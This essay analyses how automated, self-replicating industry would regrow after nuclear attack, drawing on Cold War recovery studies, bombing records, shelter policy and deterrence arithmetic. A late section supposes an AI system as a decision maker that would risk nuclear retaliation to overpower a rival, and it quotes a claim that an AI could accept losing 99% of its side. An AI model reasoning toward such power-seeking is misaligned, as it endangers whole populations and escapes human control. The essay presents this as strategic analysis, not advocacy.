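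Salvaging buildings and machines that a country no longer needs would probably speed up recovery only slightly. Binder tested a similar idea by letting the planner scrap part of America's roughly $50 trillion of buildings and equipment and reuse the materials. This saved only a few months, even when the planner recovered an unrealistically large share. People were still using most of those assets, and much of the rest was housing, which is little use for making turbines. A war that killed many people would leave more buildings empty, but most would be homes, shops and offices.

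### Debris, fallout and survivors

Regrowth would start later than in the formula, which has growth resume as soon as the strike ends. People or machines would first have to find out which plants still worked, clear the roads and reconnect the power lines. A dispersed industry could build on open ground instead of clearing rubble, but it would still need to reconnect the surviving sites.

Fallout, the radioactive dust from nuclear explosions near the ground, would hinder robots less than people, because robots don't get radiation sickness. But very intense radiation damages electronics, and fallout would keep human engineers away from any plant that still needed them. Nobody has measured how long these problems would delay an automated industry.

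A fixed delay adds to the regrowth time, so it matters most for the fastest-growing industries. If clearing and repairs took six months, a four-year regrowth would take four and a half years, but an industry that doubles every month and starts from 1% would need more than a year instead of 6.6 months. Regrowth in months therefore requires the industry to clear roads and repair power lines as quickly as it builds factories.

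Survivors need food, clean water, heat and shelter, and whatever the industry makes for them can't be used for its own growth. *The Effects of Nuclear War* describes the result as a race in which a country has to restore production enough to cover consumption and wear on equipment before its stocks run out. If it fails, people consume less, which weakens production further, and the economy spirals downwards. Cold War planners studied this race in detail, but for economies in which the survivors were also the workforce.

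A small change to the formula produces the same race for an automated industry. Let c be the output the survivors need, as a share of what the industry produced before the strike, and suppose the industry reinvests everything else. Then

regrowth time = T × log2((1 − c)/(s − c))

Suppose the survivors need 5% of the old output and the doubling time, T, is 1.2 years. If 10% of capacity survives, regrowth takes 5.1 years, compared with 4.0 if the survivors needed none of the output. If 6% survives, it takes 7.9 years instead of 4.9. If only 5% survives, the survivors need everything the industry makes, so it can't grow without stockpiles or foreign aid to feed them.

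An automated industry doesn't need the survivors' labour, so supporting them only slows its growth. A government could therefore rebuild faster by neglecting its people, but the gain might be small while the mix of industries was still wrong. In Binder's model, saving more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up growth, because growth is limited by how fast the machinery and metal industries can expand, and factories built for other goods, such as food, can't make machine tools.

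### Regrowth under repeated attack

So far the rival has struck once and stopped. Suppose instead that it attacks at regular intervals and destroys the same share of capacity, d, each time. Between attacks, capacity grows by a factor of 2^(interval/T). Each attack leaves 1 − d of it. Capacity therefore rises from one attack to the next only if (1 − d) × 2^(interval/T) is greater than 1, or

d < 1 − 2^(−interval/T)

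The table gives the largest share the industry could lose each time without shrinking.

| Doubling time | Attack every month | Attack every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 99.98% |
| 1.2 years | 4.7% | 44% |
| 2.2 years | 2.6% | 27% |

An industry that doubles every month could survive almost any yearly attack that left a working seed. One that doubles every 1.2 years could survive losing up to 44% each year. A small industry can reach that limit by losing only a few sites.

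In the invented country, 200 of the 1,000 sites survive the first strike. The rival needs about 110 warheads to destroy 88 of those, or 44%. The industry takes a year to grow from the remaining 112 sites back to 200, and then loses another 88 if the rival fires 110 more warheads. Before the war, destroying 44% of the country's sites would have taken about 550 warheads. The rival thus needs far fewer warheads to keep the industry down than to cripple it in the first place, which is one reason to hold some in reserve.

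The rival would have to keep to this schedule. If it skipped a year, the industry would grow from 200 sites to 356, and the next 110 warheads would destroy only a quarter of them. The example also assumes that the rival can find the new sites and still has warheads and a working command system years after the war began.

Allied bombers held down production at Leuna, Germany's largest plant for making oil from coal, by bombing it repeatedly. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey reports that bombers stopped production there on 12 May 1944, and that several thousand workers had part of the plant running again in about ten days. Bombers returned on 28 May. The plant restarted on 3 June and was back to 75% of capacity in early July, when another raid stopped production for two days.

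The Allies attacked the Leuna synthetic oil plant 22 times. From the first raid to the end of the war, its output averaged 9% of capacity, even though repairs often took only days. Across the synthetic oil plants, output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 in September. German workers had a saying: "Today we have finished rebuilding the plants and tomorrow the bombers will come again." The ball-bearing factories recovered when the Allies left them alone for four months after the second big raid.

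Keeping that one plant down took 6,552 bomber flights and 18,328 tons of bombs. The Germans had a large undamaged economy to draw on, and assigned as many as 350,000 people to repairing, rebuilding and dispersing the oil plants. After a large nuclear strike, a country would have far less left to repair each site with.

Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power stations are a current example of one side destroying infrastructure while the other repairs it. According to the International Energy Agency, Ukraine had about 38 gigawatts of power plants it could run on demand before 2022. By the spring of 2024 it had 12 gigawatts, and it restored 3 gigawatts before the following winter.

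Russia damaged or destroyed about nine gigawatts of Ukraine's generating capacity during the 2025–26 heating season, more than half of what had been available before that winter, according to *Racing against the next winter* (OSW, 2026), a report from a Polish research institute. Ukraine's economy minister said, "Much of this was rebuilt, and then attacked and destroyed again" (Volokita, 2026, *Russia has damaged 8.5 GW of power generation since October 2025*). Repair crews had restored more than four gigawatts by early April, according to the energy minister's figures (Kyrychenko, 2026, *Ukrainian energy workers restore more than 4 GW of generation*).

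A country that loses half its generating capacity every year has to double what remains each year to stay level. Ukraine's crews have worked remarkably fast, but not fast enough to do that. The comparison is rough, because repairing a damaged unit is much quicker than building a new one, and a unit that Russia hits twice may appear twice in the total. Even so, Russia has done this damage without nuclear weapons. A rival that had used up its warheads might also be able to slow regrowth with ordinary missiles and drones, if it could still make them.

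### Falling behind undamaged countries

A country that regrows completely may still have suffered a lasting loss, because other countries keep growing in the meantime. Suppose the leading state and a third country both double their industry every T, and a strike reduces the leading state's industry to a fraction s of its former size. The ratio of the leading state's industry to the third country's also falls to s times its former value, and it stays there as long as both grow at the same rate.

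A shorter doubling time, T, restores lost capacity sooner but does not change this ratio. An industry that doubles every month and loses 90% of its capacity is back to its old size in 3.3 months. If the third country's industry started out the same size, it is by then ten times as large, and it stays ten times as large as long as both grow at the same rate.

A strike sets the leading state back by its regrowth time, so it stays ahead of the third country only if its lead was longer than that. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. If the invented country has a two-year lead and T is 1.2 years, the strike would set it back less than two months with 10,000 sites, leaving it well ahead, but 2.8 years with 1,000 sites, putting it behind.

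This weakens the conclusion that retaliation can no longer do lasting harm to industry. A government that wants automation mainly to outgrow its competitors could fear a permanent loss of rank almost as much as a permanent loss of factories. But the threat depends on some competitor escaping the war. If the strike and the reply ruined every large economy to the same degree, their ranking would stay the same.

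The leading state could catch up if it reinvested more than the third country. If it started five times smaller and doubled every 1.2 years while the third country doubled every 2.2 years, it would catch up in about six years. But it would have to reinvest more while supporting the survivors of a nuclear war, and the third country could respond by reinvesting more too.

Experience curves could widen the gap, because the larger economy would learn faster and therefore grow faster. The struck country would keep what it had already learned if its records survived, but it would learn more slowly after the strike.

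The third country's exponential growth would eventually slow as it ran short of land, sunlight or ore. The struck country could then catch up in size, unless the third country had used its lead to take resources they both needed.

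## Cold War studies of economic recovery from nuclear attack

American analysts argued about economic recovery from nuclear war for three decades before anyone connected the question with self-replicating industry. RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, covered shelters, long-term fallout and economic recovery in its *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958). It hoped that such preparations would make an attack less catastrophic and give the United States more freedom of action. The second hope is an early version of the idea that a country able to rebuild is harder to threaten.

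### Kahn's two countries

Herman Kahn, who led the RAND study, rejected the common belief that all-out nuclear war would mean mutual annihilation. In *How Many Can Be Saved* (1959), he called such a war a "limited catastrophe" and argued that its limits might depend sharply on a country's preparations.

Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) divides the United States into two imaginary countries. The A country consists of the 50 to 100 largest urban areas, and the B country consists of the remaining smaller cities, towns and countryside. Kahn argued that only the B country could survive without the other, and he thought it had enough industry and skill to rebuild the A country in about ten years.

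The book's best-known table estimates how long the American economy would take to recover from wars of different sizes. The United States then had about 180 million people.

| Deaths | Years to recover |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

Kahn called the possible outcomes of a nuclear war "tragic but distinguishable". He thought the public in the early 1950s had found it hard to distinguish between 2 million deaths and 100 million, according to Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010).

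The figures look like rounded judgements rather than the output of a model. Recovery time rises roughly in proportion to the number of deaths, whereas in the regrowth formula it rises with the logarithm of the damage. Kahn used deaths as a rough measure of a war's damage to the country, so his table can't separate the loss of workers from the loss of factories.

Kahn cited the Soviet Union in the Second World War as one precedent for recovery. According to him, Germany occupied an area with 40% of the country's people and industry, and the Soviet Union lost a third of its wealth but rebuilt in six years. Growing back from two-thirds in six years requires growth of about 7% a year, which would double an economy roughly every ten years. The Soviet Union recovered quickly without robots, but it had won the war, kept most of its industry and had no enemy still bombing it.

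Kahn listed seven optimistic assumptions behind his estimates. He assumed that the political situation would be favourable, that survivors would get through the first months and patch up the damage, that the economy would keep its momentum, and that someone would deal with specific bottlenecks. He also assumed that people would keep their habits of work and thrift, that they would accept looser limits on radiation, and that his analysis left out nothing important. The main criticism is that several of these assumptions come close to assuming recovery itself.

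The B country also has to escape the attack. That was more plausible in the late 1950s, when the Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach America. *Nuclear Crash*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study by Sastry, Romm and Tsipis (1987), reports that the two superpowers had nearly 50,000 nuclear weapons between them by 1987. It also cites a 1978 estimate that half of American industry lay within fewer than 800 circles, each with a radius of at most 1.7 miles. An enemy with thousands of warheads could attack small industrial towns as well as large cities.

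### Winter's viability problem

Sidney Winter, an economist at RAND, studied the race to restore production before stocks run out.

Suppose the survivors need 100 truckloads of food and fuel a month, have 600 stored and can produce only 50 a month. If monthly production rises by five truckloads each month, it meets their needs after ten months, and they have used less than half of the store. If it rises by only two, the store runs out in the 19th month, when they are producing 86. The downward spiral can therefore begin while the factories are standing and production is rising.

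Winter warned a House subcommittee in 1961 of "a spiral of cumulative disorganization" that would end only at a much lower level of economic life (quoted in Sastry et al.).

In *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War*, Winter (1963) sought the limits of what a damaged economy could produce and did not try to predict its actual output. He counted a solution as satisfactory only if it could last. On this basis, he tentatively judged how heavy an attack would make viability unlikely in an unprepared country.

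The method is better at identifying failure than success. Recovery is impossible without outside help if even perfect use of the surviving resources can't feed people and replace worn-out equipment. When the resources would be enough if used perfectly, recovery still depends on how well frightened and scattered people organise themselves, which production limits don't measure.

Hirshleifer (1965), in *Economic Recovery*, also published by RAND, was more hopeful. He expected a period of privation but concluded that history does not justify pessimism about ultimate recovery. Both economists could be right, because Hirshleifer's conclusion is about the long run and Winter was worried about the months a country must survive to reach it.

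### The Office of Technology Assessment's four cases

*The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, compares four kinds of attack: a single weapon on a city, ten missiles on oil refineries, an attack on nuclear forces, and thousands of warheads on military and economic targets. The Office chose them to show how the effects differ and did not claim that any was likely. It assumed that no further attacks would follow each one, and called that assumption "questionable at best".

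*The Effects of Nuclear War* predicts that recovery from the attack on refineries would be possible, although the economic damage and social dislocation could be immense. The attack on nuclear forces would only slightly impair the country's capacity for growth, but replacing the dead would take decades. The Office doubted that the United States would ever again be an organised and powerful industrial country after the largest attack.

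Most of the doubts about recovery in *The Effects of Nuclear War* concern the surviving population. A few million survivors could run a fairly modern economy in favourable circumstances, but country people would be more likely to survive than city people, so the survivors would lack some industrial and technical skills. In the Soviet version of the largest attack, the report predicts that production would fall before it rose, as factories used up their supplies and transport ran out of fuel. Many workers would be sick, caring for the sick or in the army.

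The Office declined to quantify any of this and considered the speed of recovery, and even whether a genuine recovery was possible, to be "beyond calculation". An appendix adds that government analysts had not yet properly formulated the question. This fairly describes the evidence in 1979, but it does not tell a reader how large an attack a country could recover from.

The largest case is also a poor model of retaliation. The Office wanted to examine purely retaliatory strikes, but in every government study it could obtain, the Soviet Union struck first. A state retaliating after losing much of its arsenal would have fewer warheads to fire.

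### The MIT simulation

Some government contractors calculated recovery times. In 1973 a computer model from the Stanford Research Institute predicted that the American economy would recover fully within 15 years, whether the attack used 4% or 20% of the Soviet arsenal. Sastry and colleagues objected that in models of this kind the economy returns to steady growth almost immediately after the attack, so the models can hardly predict anything except recovery.

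They used a different model, which consultants had built for the Federal Emergency Management Agency in 1980. According to *Development of a dynamic model to evaluate economic recovery*, the original version divides the economy into 13 sectors and simulates each sector's production, finance, jobs and wages in steps of at most three weeks. In this model, a shortage in one sector can reduce output in the others, so the economy can shrink as well as grow.

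The table gives the main results before the MIT team added any effects on morale. GNP is gross national product, a measure of the country's total output.

| Attack | Industry destroyed | People killed at once | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal damage to every sector | 40% | 40% | GNP recovers in about 25 years |
| The same, with fuel for transport cut off | 40% | 40% | GNP stays near a quarter of its old level for 25 years |
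| 239 warheads on energy and ports | 8% | 8% | GNP falls by more than half within a year |
| 331 warheads on energy, ports and key industries | 16% | 12% | Similar, but less stable in the first years |

The 239 warheads made up less than 2% of Soviet destructive power, by the usual measure. They would hit refineries, ports, oil reserves and pipeline junctions in 481 cities, towns and suburbs, many of which belong to Kahn's B country.

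In the simulation, most factories survive this attack, but trucks and trains soon run out of fuel. Almost 60% of the population dies within two years, mostly from hunger, because food from the farming states doesn't reach coastal cities. Sastry and colleagues accept that people might move to the farmland. Fewer would then starve, but GNP would settle at an even lower level.

Uneven damage matters even more here than in the toy economy. The attack on energy destroys a fifth as much industry as the uniform 40% attack but does more lasting harm.

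Imports can keep a damaged economy going. When the 40% attack stops all imports, GNP hardly changes if trade returns to normal in five years, but the economy collapses if trade takes ten years to return. The MIT team uses "collapse" to mean the end of a nationally integrated economy, though local farms and workshops could continue.

The weakest part of the study is its treatment of the fuel shortage. No country has lost nearly all its refineries at once, so Sastry and colleagues had to assume how long transport would take to recover. In their main version, transport stops holding back the economy after a year to 18 months. If it takes three years, GNP stays at about a tenth of its old level. The collapse therefore depends partly on this assumption, though even a shortage of a few months did lasting damage in their tests.

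Outsiders have misjudged recovery times before, as the Americans did after bombing German ball-bearing plants in World War II. A country short of fuel might ration it, burn wood or coal, or repair one refinery much sooner than a model predicts.

Morale is just as hard to quantify. The team tried two settings, "mild" and "moderate", which cut public confidence by 20% and by half, respectively, if people's standard of living dropped to half of what they wanted. Lower confidence made people work less productively or stop working. After the attack on energy, GNP stayed at about a quarter of its pre-attack level for 20 years under the mild setting, while the economy collapsed within three years under the moderate one. Even the 40% attack, which otherwise ended in recovery, led to collapse under the moderate setting.

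Other assumptions favoured recovery. The team left out fallout and the electromagnetic pulse, and assumed that banks and communications kept working and that a central authority sent scarce goods where they would do most good. They asked readers to trust the trends in their results more than the exact levels. The study is therefore good evidence that attacks on shared inputs do disproportionate damage, but much weaker evidence that 239 warheads would end the American economy.

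### Bombed cities in Japan and Germany

Real cities have recovered from severe destruction. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Davis and Weinstein compared the growth of 303 Japanese cities before and after the American bombing of the Second World War. If the bombing had a permanent effect, a bombed city's share of the national population would stay low, but if the effect was temporary, the hardest-hit cities would later grow faster than the rest.

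The bombed cities did grow faster. After allowing for prewar growth, Davis and Weinstein estimate that the cities had made up about three-quarters of their lost growth by 1960 and all of it by 1965. Government reconstruction money contributed little to this recovery, since much of it went to rural areas.

In most cities, bombing destroyed buildings and drove people out but killed few of them. Deaths averaged about 1% of the population among the 144 cities with casualties, so recovery mostly meant refugees coming home. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are harder tests of recovery because a larger share of their people died. The atomic bombs immediately killed 20.8% of Hiroshima's people and 8.5% of Nagasaki's, according to the study's data, which undercount the dead. Both cities returned to their earlier growth trends, though Hiroshima took somewhat longer than most cities.

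Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, found that the pattern of activity in Hiroshima recovered within five years of the atomic bombing. In their model, the recovery came largely from the advantages people gain from being near one another. According to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, other researchers found a similar recovery in West German cities, but East German cities, under communist rule, followed a different path. This suggests that a city's economic system affects whether it recovers.

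These studies are good evidence against the idea that a nuclear explosion makes a place permanently useless. They are much weaker evidence about how a whole country recovers, because they measure each city's size relative to other cities. If every city in Japan had lost half its people and never regained them, each city's share of the total city population would have stayed the same.

Hiroshima could also get trains, food and new residents from the rest of Japan. Kyoto was almost untouched, Sapporo had escaped heavy bombing, and about 6.6 million soldiers and civilians returned from overseas after the war. A country that lost most of its cities in a week would have far fewer places to draw on. Hiroshima is therefore a fair model of one destroyed site among thousands of working ones in a dispersed robotic industry, but a poor model of an industry that has lost 99% of its capacity.

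### What automation would change

Automation would remove much of what worried the Office of Technology Assessment. An industry without human workers wouldn't need surviving engineers or welders, and copies of its AI systems could preserve skills that would otherwise be lost when cities were destroyed. Its recovery would also depend less on Kahn's assumption about radiation limits.

Recovery would also be faster if damage were evenly spread. The MIT model took about 25 years to recover from losing 40% of every sector. An automated industry that doubles every 1.2 years would need about 11 months to recover from the same loss, according to the regrowth formula.

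Morale would matter less too. Robots don't stay home to nurse relatives or stop working because their living standards have fallen. The MIT team assumed a central authority that knows about every shortage and sends goods to the right place, which was unrealistic for a ruined human economy. AI systems might come closer to it, but only if enough computers and communication links survived and somebody with recognised authority set their priorities. After an attack on the capital, several officials or generals might give the same factories conflicting orders.

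Winter's race would become two races, one for the survivors and one for the machines. The survivors' food would run out as quickly as before, but the machines would have longer, because robots need no food in storage and equipment takes years to wear out. The industry might therefore remain viable when the population does not, an outcome that makes little sense in the older studies because the people were the workforce.

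Automation would still leave bottlenecks, though it might remove the worst one in the MIT study, because factories that run on their own solar panels don't depend on refineries. Chip plants and data centres could become the new bottlenecks. Chip plants might be even harder to do without than refineries, because a robot may need a processor that only one plant makes, while a truck can run on fuel from any refinery.

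The MIT team included semiconductor plants among the targets of its larger attack, but its model could not isolate their loss because it grouped industries into broad sectors. For example, the attack destroyed more than half the capacity to make motors, generators, engines and turbines, but the model showed a loss of only 17% in the sector that makes capital equipment. Binder's tables have the same weakness, since they include chips in a larger sector. An analyst using either the model or the tables could conclude that an industry would recover even though it had lost the one part it couldn't replace.

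Kahn's remaining assumptions would be no safer than they were in 1960. He assumed a favourable political situation, which requires that the enemy has stopped attacking. He also assumed that he had left out nothing important, but scientists have since calculated that smoke from burning cities could dim sunlight around the world for years. A solar-powered industry would then have less energy to rebuild with.

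## Why human populations remain at risk, and whom their loss would deter

In Kahn's casualty table, recovery takes longer the more people die, partly because the dead include the workers who would have rebuilt the country. Full automation ends a country's dependence on its people as labour, but their deaths are no smaller a loss, because a state exists, at least in principle, to protect its people.

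### What can't regrow

A new factory can replace a destroyed one if it makes the same things, because a factory matters for what it makes. But people matter to themselves and to those who know them, so later births don't replace the dead. In this sense, a population that has lost a quarter of its members never recovers, even if it returns to its earlier size.

Even the numbers recover slowly. If a strike kills a fraction f of the population and the survivors increase at a yearly rate g, the country regains its earlier number after

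ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(1 + g) years

This is the regrowth formula again with a very long doubling time, about 70 years at 1% growth.

| Share lost | Industry that doubles every 1.2 years | Population growing 1% a year | Population growing 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 months | 11 years | 21 years |
| 25% | 6 months | 29 years | 58 years |
| 50% | 1.2 years | 70 years | 139 years |

In many rich countries births no longer make up for deaths, so a population reduced by nuclear war would never recover without immigration. Immigrants could restore it if enough people were willing to move there so soon after the war.

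Premise 1 is that retaliation deters by causing lasting loss. If so, killing people is the most powerful threat a rival has, because no other loss lasts as long. Anyone who relies on premise 1 to dismiss the threat to factories must therefore take the threat to people even more seriously.

The measures that protect the invented country's industry don't protect its people. If the rival aims some of its warheads at cities, the number of deaths depends on how many warheads arrive, how many people live there and how well they can shelter. It doesn't depend on the number of factories or their doubling time, so spreading the industry over more sites leaves everyone in the cities in as much danger as before.

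Automation might save some lives, because robot factories can stand far from any town, and a warhead that hits one would kill fewer people than a warhead that hits an old industrial city. This benefit lasts only while a rival keeps aiming at factories. If the rival can no longer do lasting harm to the factories, it has a reason to aim at cities instead.

Attacks on remote targets also kill people far away. *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues, 2001), a Natural Resources Defense Council report, simulated an American attack on Russia's nuclear forces with about 1,300 warheads. None was aimed at a city, yet between 8 and 12 million people died in the simulation because explosions near the ground spread fallout across the country. The total depended on the wind and on whether people had shelter. A strike on thousands of scattered factories could kill people in the same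 way.

### How few warheads threaten a quarter of a population

To update McNamara's benchmark, McKinzie and colleagues used census-based data for 1999 to calculate how many 475-kiloton warheads it would take to threaten a quarter of a country's population. They found it would take 124 for the United States, 51 for Russia and 368 for China. China's figure is the highest mainly because a quarter of its population was 320 million people.

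These rough figures count everyone who lives close enough to an explosion to be caught in the resulting fires, though some would survive, and they assume that every warhead arrives and works. But for the largest arsenals, the estimate could be several times too low without changing the conclusion. Nine countries had about 12,187 warheads between them at the beginning of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which is updated regularly. The United States and Russia have 86% of them. The other seven countries have at most a few hundred each, so an error in the estimate would matter much more for them, as would the leading state destroying or intercepting most of their warheads.

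By contrast, if 124 warheads attacked the invented country's 10,000 equal sites, and each had an 80% chance of destroying its target, they would destroy only about 1% of its industry. If that industry doubled every 1.2 years, the country would replace the loss in about a week.

### Shelters for everyone

Under premise 4, the leading state can either protect its population or do without it. Switzerland has done more than almost any other country to protect its people from nuclear war. It has over 370,000 nuclear shelters and guarantees a place to each of its 9 million people (Schmitz, *How Switzerland became the nuclear bomb shelter capital of the world*, 2026). That is about 24 people per shelter. The guarantee dates from a 1963 law and includes foreigners and refugees (Reuters, *Switzerland plans revamp of Cold War-era nuclear bunker network*, 2024).

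These shelters usually serve as ordinary rooms. According to the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Shelters for the population*, people may use them as cellars, playrooms, club premises or archives, and the largest are underground car parks. Officials base the number of places on the permanent population, people who have lived in the country for more than a year, so some areas have more places than residents. If too many people came, a shelter could temporarily hold more than its planned number.

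Swissinfo reports that an unpublished Swiss federal plan would abolish private shelters with fewer than seven places. Their ventilation units are more than 40 years old, nobody makes replacements any more, and refitting the shelters would cost more than it is worth. The planners also thought there were too many small shelters for the civil defence force to manage in an emergency.

An automated industry could solve most of these problems. Robots could dig shelters, build new ventilation units and inspect every cellar in the country. At an invented price of $3,000 per place, sheltering 300 million people would cost $900 billion, or 4.5% of the $20 trillion that the invented country's industry is worth. After that industry had doubled three times, the share would be about 0.6%. A leading state that wanted shelters for everyone could afford them.

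Automation would also help staff civil defence. *The Effects of Nuclear War* reports that the United States of the 1970s had more fallout shelter spaces than people, counting subways, tunnels and basements. But the country would have had to train an estimated 2.4 million people during a crisis to measure radiation. Cheap instruments and robots could do that job instead.

The Swiss system is good evidence that a rich country can build underground shelter for its whole population, but much weaker evidence that people in those shelters would survive a nuclear attack on their own cities. No war has tested the shelters. Neutral Switzerland also has more reason to fear fallout from its neighbours' wars than a direct attack, whereas the leading state would be the target.

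### Warning time, fallout and long stays

A shelter protects only the people who reach it in time. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and detecting the launch and deciding to sound the alarm take up some of that time. People can reach a cellar under their own house in the time left, but it can't withstand a nearby explosion.

Much stronger shelters exist. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani mentions command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Robots might one day dig enough of these for a whole city, but residents would still have to reach them within minutes.

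People some distance from the explosions have longer to find shelter, because fallout takes time to arrive. *The Effects of Nuclear War* estimates this time at between 30 minutes and more than a day, and considers it probably unfeasible to evacuate people from areas of heavy fallout afterwards. They would have to stay where they were, and some Soviet blast shelters may not have been habitable for long enough. The study lists public health and the stocks of food and medicine among the main uncertainties of the shelter period, and in a crowded basement these matter more than the thickness of the walls.

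The rival can also plan its attack to counter shelters. In 1978 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that blast shelters might reduce Soviet deaths to 80% of the number expected without them, but that the United States could cancel this gain by aiming more weapons at cities. Spreading the attack over a longer period would keep people underground longer and delay rescue.

### Leaving the cities

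American analysts in the 1970s disagreed sharply about what evacuation would achieve. The CIA thought the Soviet Union could markedly reduce deaths and injuries in its cities only by evacuating most of their residents. It expected this to take two or three days, or up to a week for the largest cities, and longer if transport ran short or the weather was bad.

*The Effects of Nuclear War* reports CIA casualty estimates that depended almost entirely on warning. A worst-case attack would kill or injure well over 100 million Soviet citizens. A few days of preparation would cut this by more than half, and a week would reduce it to the low tens of millions.

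The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was more sceptical. It estimated that 25 to 35 million people would die even after an evacuation, about 50 million if the United States aimed at the evacuated population, and 70 to 85 million if it also used its reserve weapons to maximise fallout. The agency added that the ruined economy couldn't support many of the evacuees and injured. An automated industry that survived could support more of them.

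The aircraft maker Boeing produced the most hopeful figures. They show how much depended on whether evacuees dug themselves shelters against fallout.

| What city people do | Soviet population killed, no fallout shelters | Soviet population killed, hastily dug shelters |
|---|---|---|
| Walk away from the city for a day | 27% | 4% |
| Follow the official evacuation plan in full | 8% | 2% |

Tests at an American laboratory suggested that families could dig such shelters in 24 to 36 hours if given tools and instructions, though frozen or muddy ground would have made this much harder. Robots with excavators could prepare the shelters years in advance. That makes the right-hand column a more reasonable guide to a future automated country than it was to the Soviet Union, although 2% of the Soviet population was still about five million people.

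The CIA's *Civil Defense Overview Report Summary*, a declassified estimate for 1978, gives immediate deaths of 72 to 137 million in the United States, where people stayed at home, and 23 to 50 million in the Soviet Union, where they had left the cities. The lower Soviet figures may partly reflect evacuation, but the comparison isn't a fair test of it. In this scenario the Soviet Union attacked first and the United States retaliated with forces it hadn't put on alert, which accounts for part of the difference.

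That scenario also shows that evacuation most helps a country that plans to start a war, because it can choose the day and empty its cities beforehand. A country that fears a surprise attack may get no warning. But the enemy would see millions of people leaving and might fire before they got away. *The Effects of Nuclear War* suggests that quieter preparations would be more ambiguous, because the other side could take them for ordinary precautions. The leading state would therefore do better with permanent shelters than with an evacuation, if it could get people into them in time.

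It could also move people out of cities permanently. In the extreme case, 300 million people would be spread evenly over 9 million square kilometres, roughly the area of the United States. A one-megaton warhead does severe damage within 7 kilometres of the explosion, an area that would contain only about 5,000 people. The blasts from a thousand of these warheads would threaten about 5 million people, less than 2% of the population, though fallout could reach many more.

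Dispersing even part of a population would reduce the danger, though no country will spread its people evenly over deserts and mountains. Robots could build the houses, and people whose jobs had disappeared would have one less reason to live in a city, but friends, schools, hospitals and theatres would still give them reasons to stay. Even factories proved hard to move under Truman's dispersal policy, and families are likely to be harder.

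Shelter and distance wouldn't protect anybody from hunger after a large war. Goldstein and Salib warn that enough explosions could cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and harvests fail. They add that a weaker state might threaten to cause one by setting off hidden weapons in remote places, with no need to hit a target. This second claim is doubtful because most of the smoke would come from burning cities. How long the cold would last and how many people would starve are uncertain, but to protect its people, a government would need several years of stored food or a way to farm with little sunlight.

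A determined leading state could therefore reduce the deaths from perhaps a quarter of its population to a few per cent if almost everything went right. For the United States, a few per cent would be more people than it has lost in all its wars. The rest of premise 4 is about whether the prospect of such losses would deter the decision-makers.

### The size of an advantage

In the comments under *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a commenter suggested that an AI could accept the loss of 99% of its own side. The post's writer replied that decision makers differ in the "size" of the advantage they need before they are willing to strike. Those who care mainly about future outcomes, can easily rebuild what they lose, or tolerate risk well need only a modest lead. Those who value what exists now, as states value their living citizens, need a lead large enough to win with almost no losses.

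A small calculation makes the idea more precise. Suppose a decision maker gains G by overpowering the rival if no retaliation follows, and loses L if it does. If q is the chance of retaliation, acting is worthwhile on average only when (1 − q)G is greater than qL, which means

q < G/(G + L)

If the loss would be 99 times the gain, the decision maker should act only when the chance of retaliation is below 1%. If the loss and gain are equal, the threshold rises to 50%.

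The next table applies this to three decision makers, using invented numbers and setting the gain at 1. Before automation, each would lose 9 from the destruction of industry and another 9 from the loss of workers and soldiers. After automation, each would lose only 0.1 from the destruction of industry, because it regrows, and nothing from the loss of labour. The decision makers differ in how much they mind people dying, apart from the lost labour. This adds a loss of 90 for an elected government, 1 for a ruler in a bunker and 0 for an AI system with no population.

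| Decision maker | Loss before automation | Highest acceptable chance of retaliation | Loss after automation | Highest acceptable chance of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government | 108 | 0.9% | 90.1 | 1.1% |
| Ruler in a bunker | 19 | 5% | 1.1 | 48% |
| AI system with no population | 18 | 5% | 0.1 | 91% |

Automation barely changes how easily the government can be deterred, because most of what it stands to lose is people. It has a much larger effect on the other two. Before automation, they needed a population's work and so had to protect that population, which let the rival threaten them through people they didn't care about.

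Real leaders don't decide this way. They may refuse to quantify the loss of cities, or may misjudge the odds, and retaliation can be partial. But the calculation shows why two people can agree on every fact about industrial regrowth and still disagree about deterrence.

### An elected government

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that leaders would not gamble even with a large technical advantage. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani imagines somebody telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president might not believe it, and even if he did, he would have to risk the country on an attack that nobody could rehearse. Winter-Levy adds that such an attack would mean launching hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief.

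This argument is strong for a government like the one in the table. Suppose its advisers put the chance of retaliation at only 0.5%, but the president thinks there is one chance in 20 that the whole analysis is wrong and the rival could retaliate. The chance of retaliation is then more than 5%, about five times what the government could accept, so doubt alone is enough to deter it. The same doubt would not deter a ruler who would accept a 48% chance of retaliation.

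Winter-Levy's historical example is the period when only the United States had nuclear weapons. It didn't use them to disarm or dominate the Soviet Union. American leaders thought the public wouldn't tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they didn't want another war or to be seen as the aggressor. Since the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons, the example shows that something other than fear of nuclear retaliation can restrain a government. For the same reason, it can't show how much a nuclear threat to American cities adds to that restraint. It also covers only one elected government soon after a world war, so it provides little evidence of how a dictator would have used the same monopoly.

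Winter-Levy also argues that leaders find the danger of nuclear war more vivid than the danger of losing an AI race. They know what a nuclear war looks like, but nobody knows how bad it would be if another state won the race. That seems right about how leaders think, though their view might change if they could see a rival's industry doubling every year.

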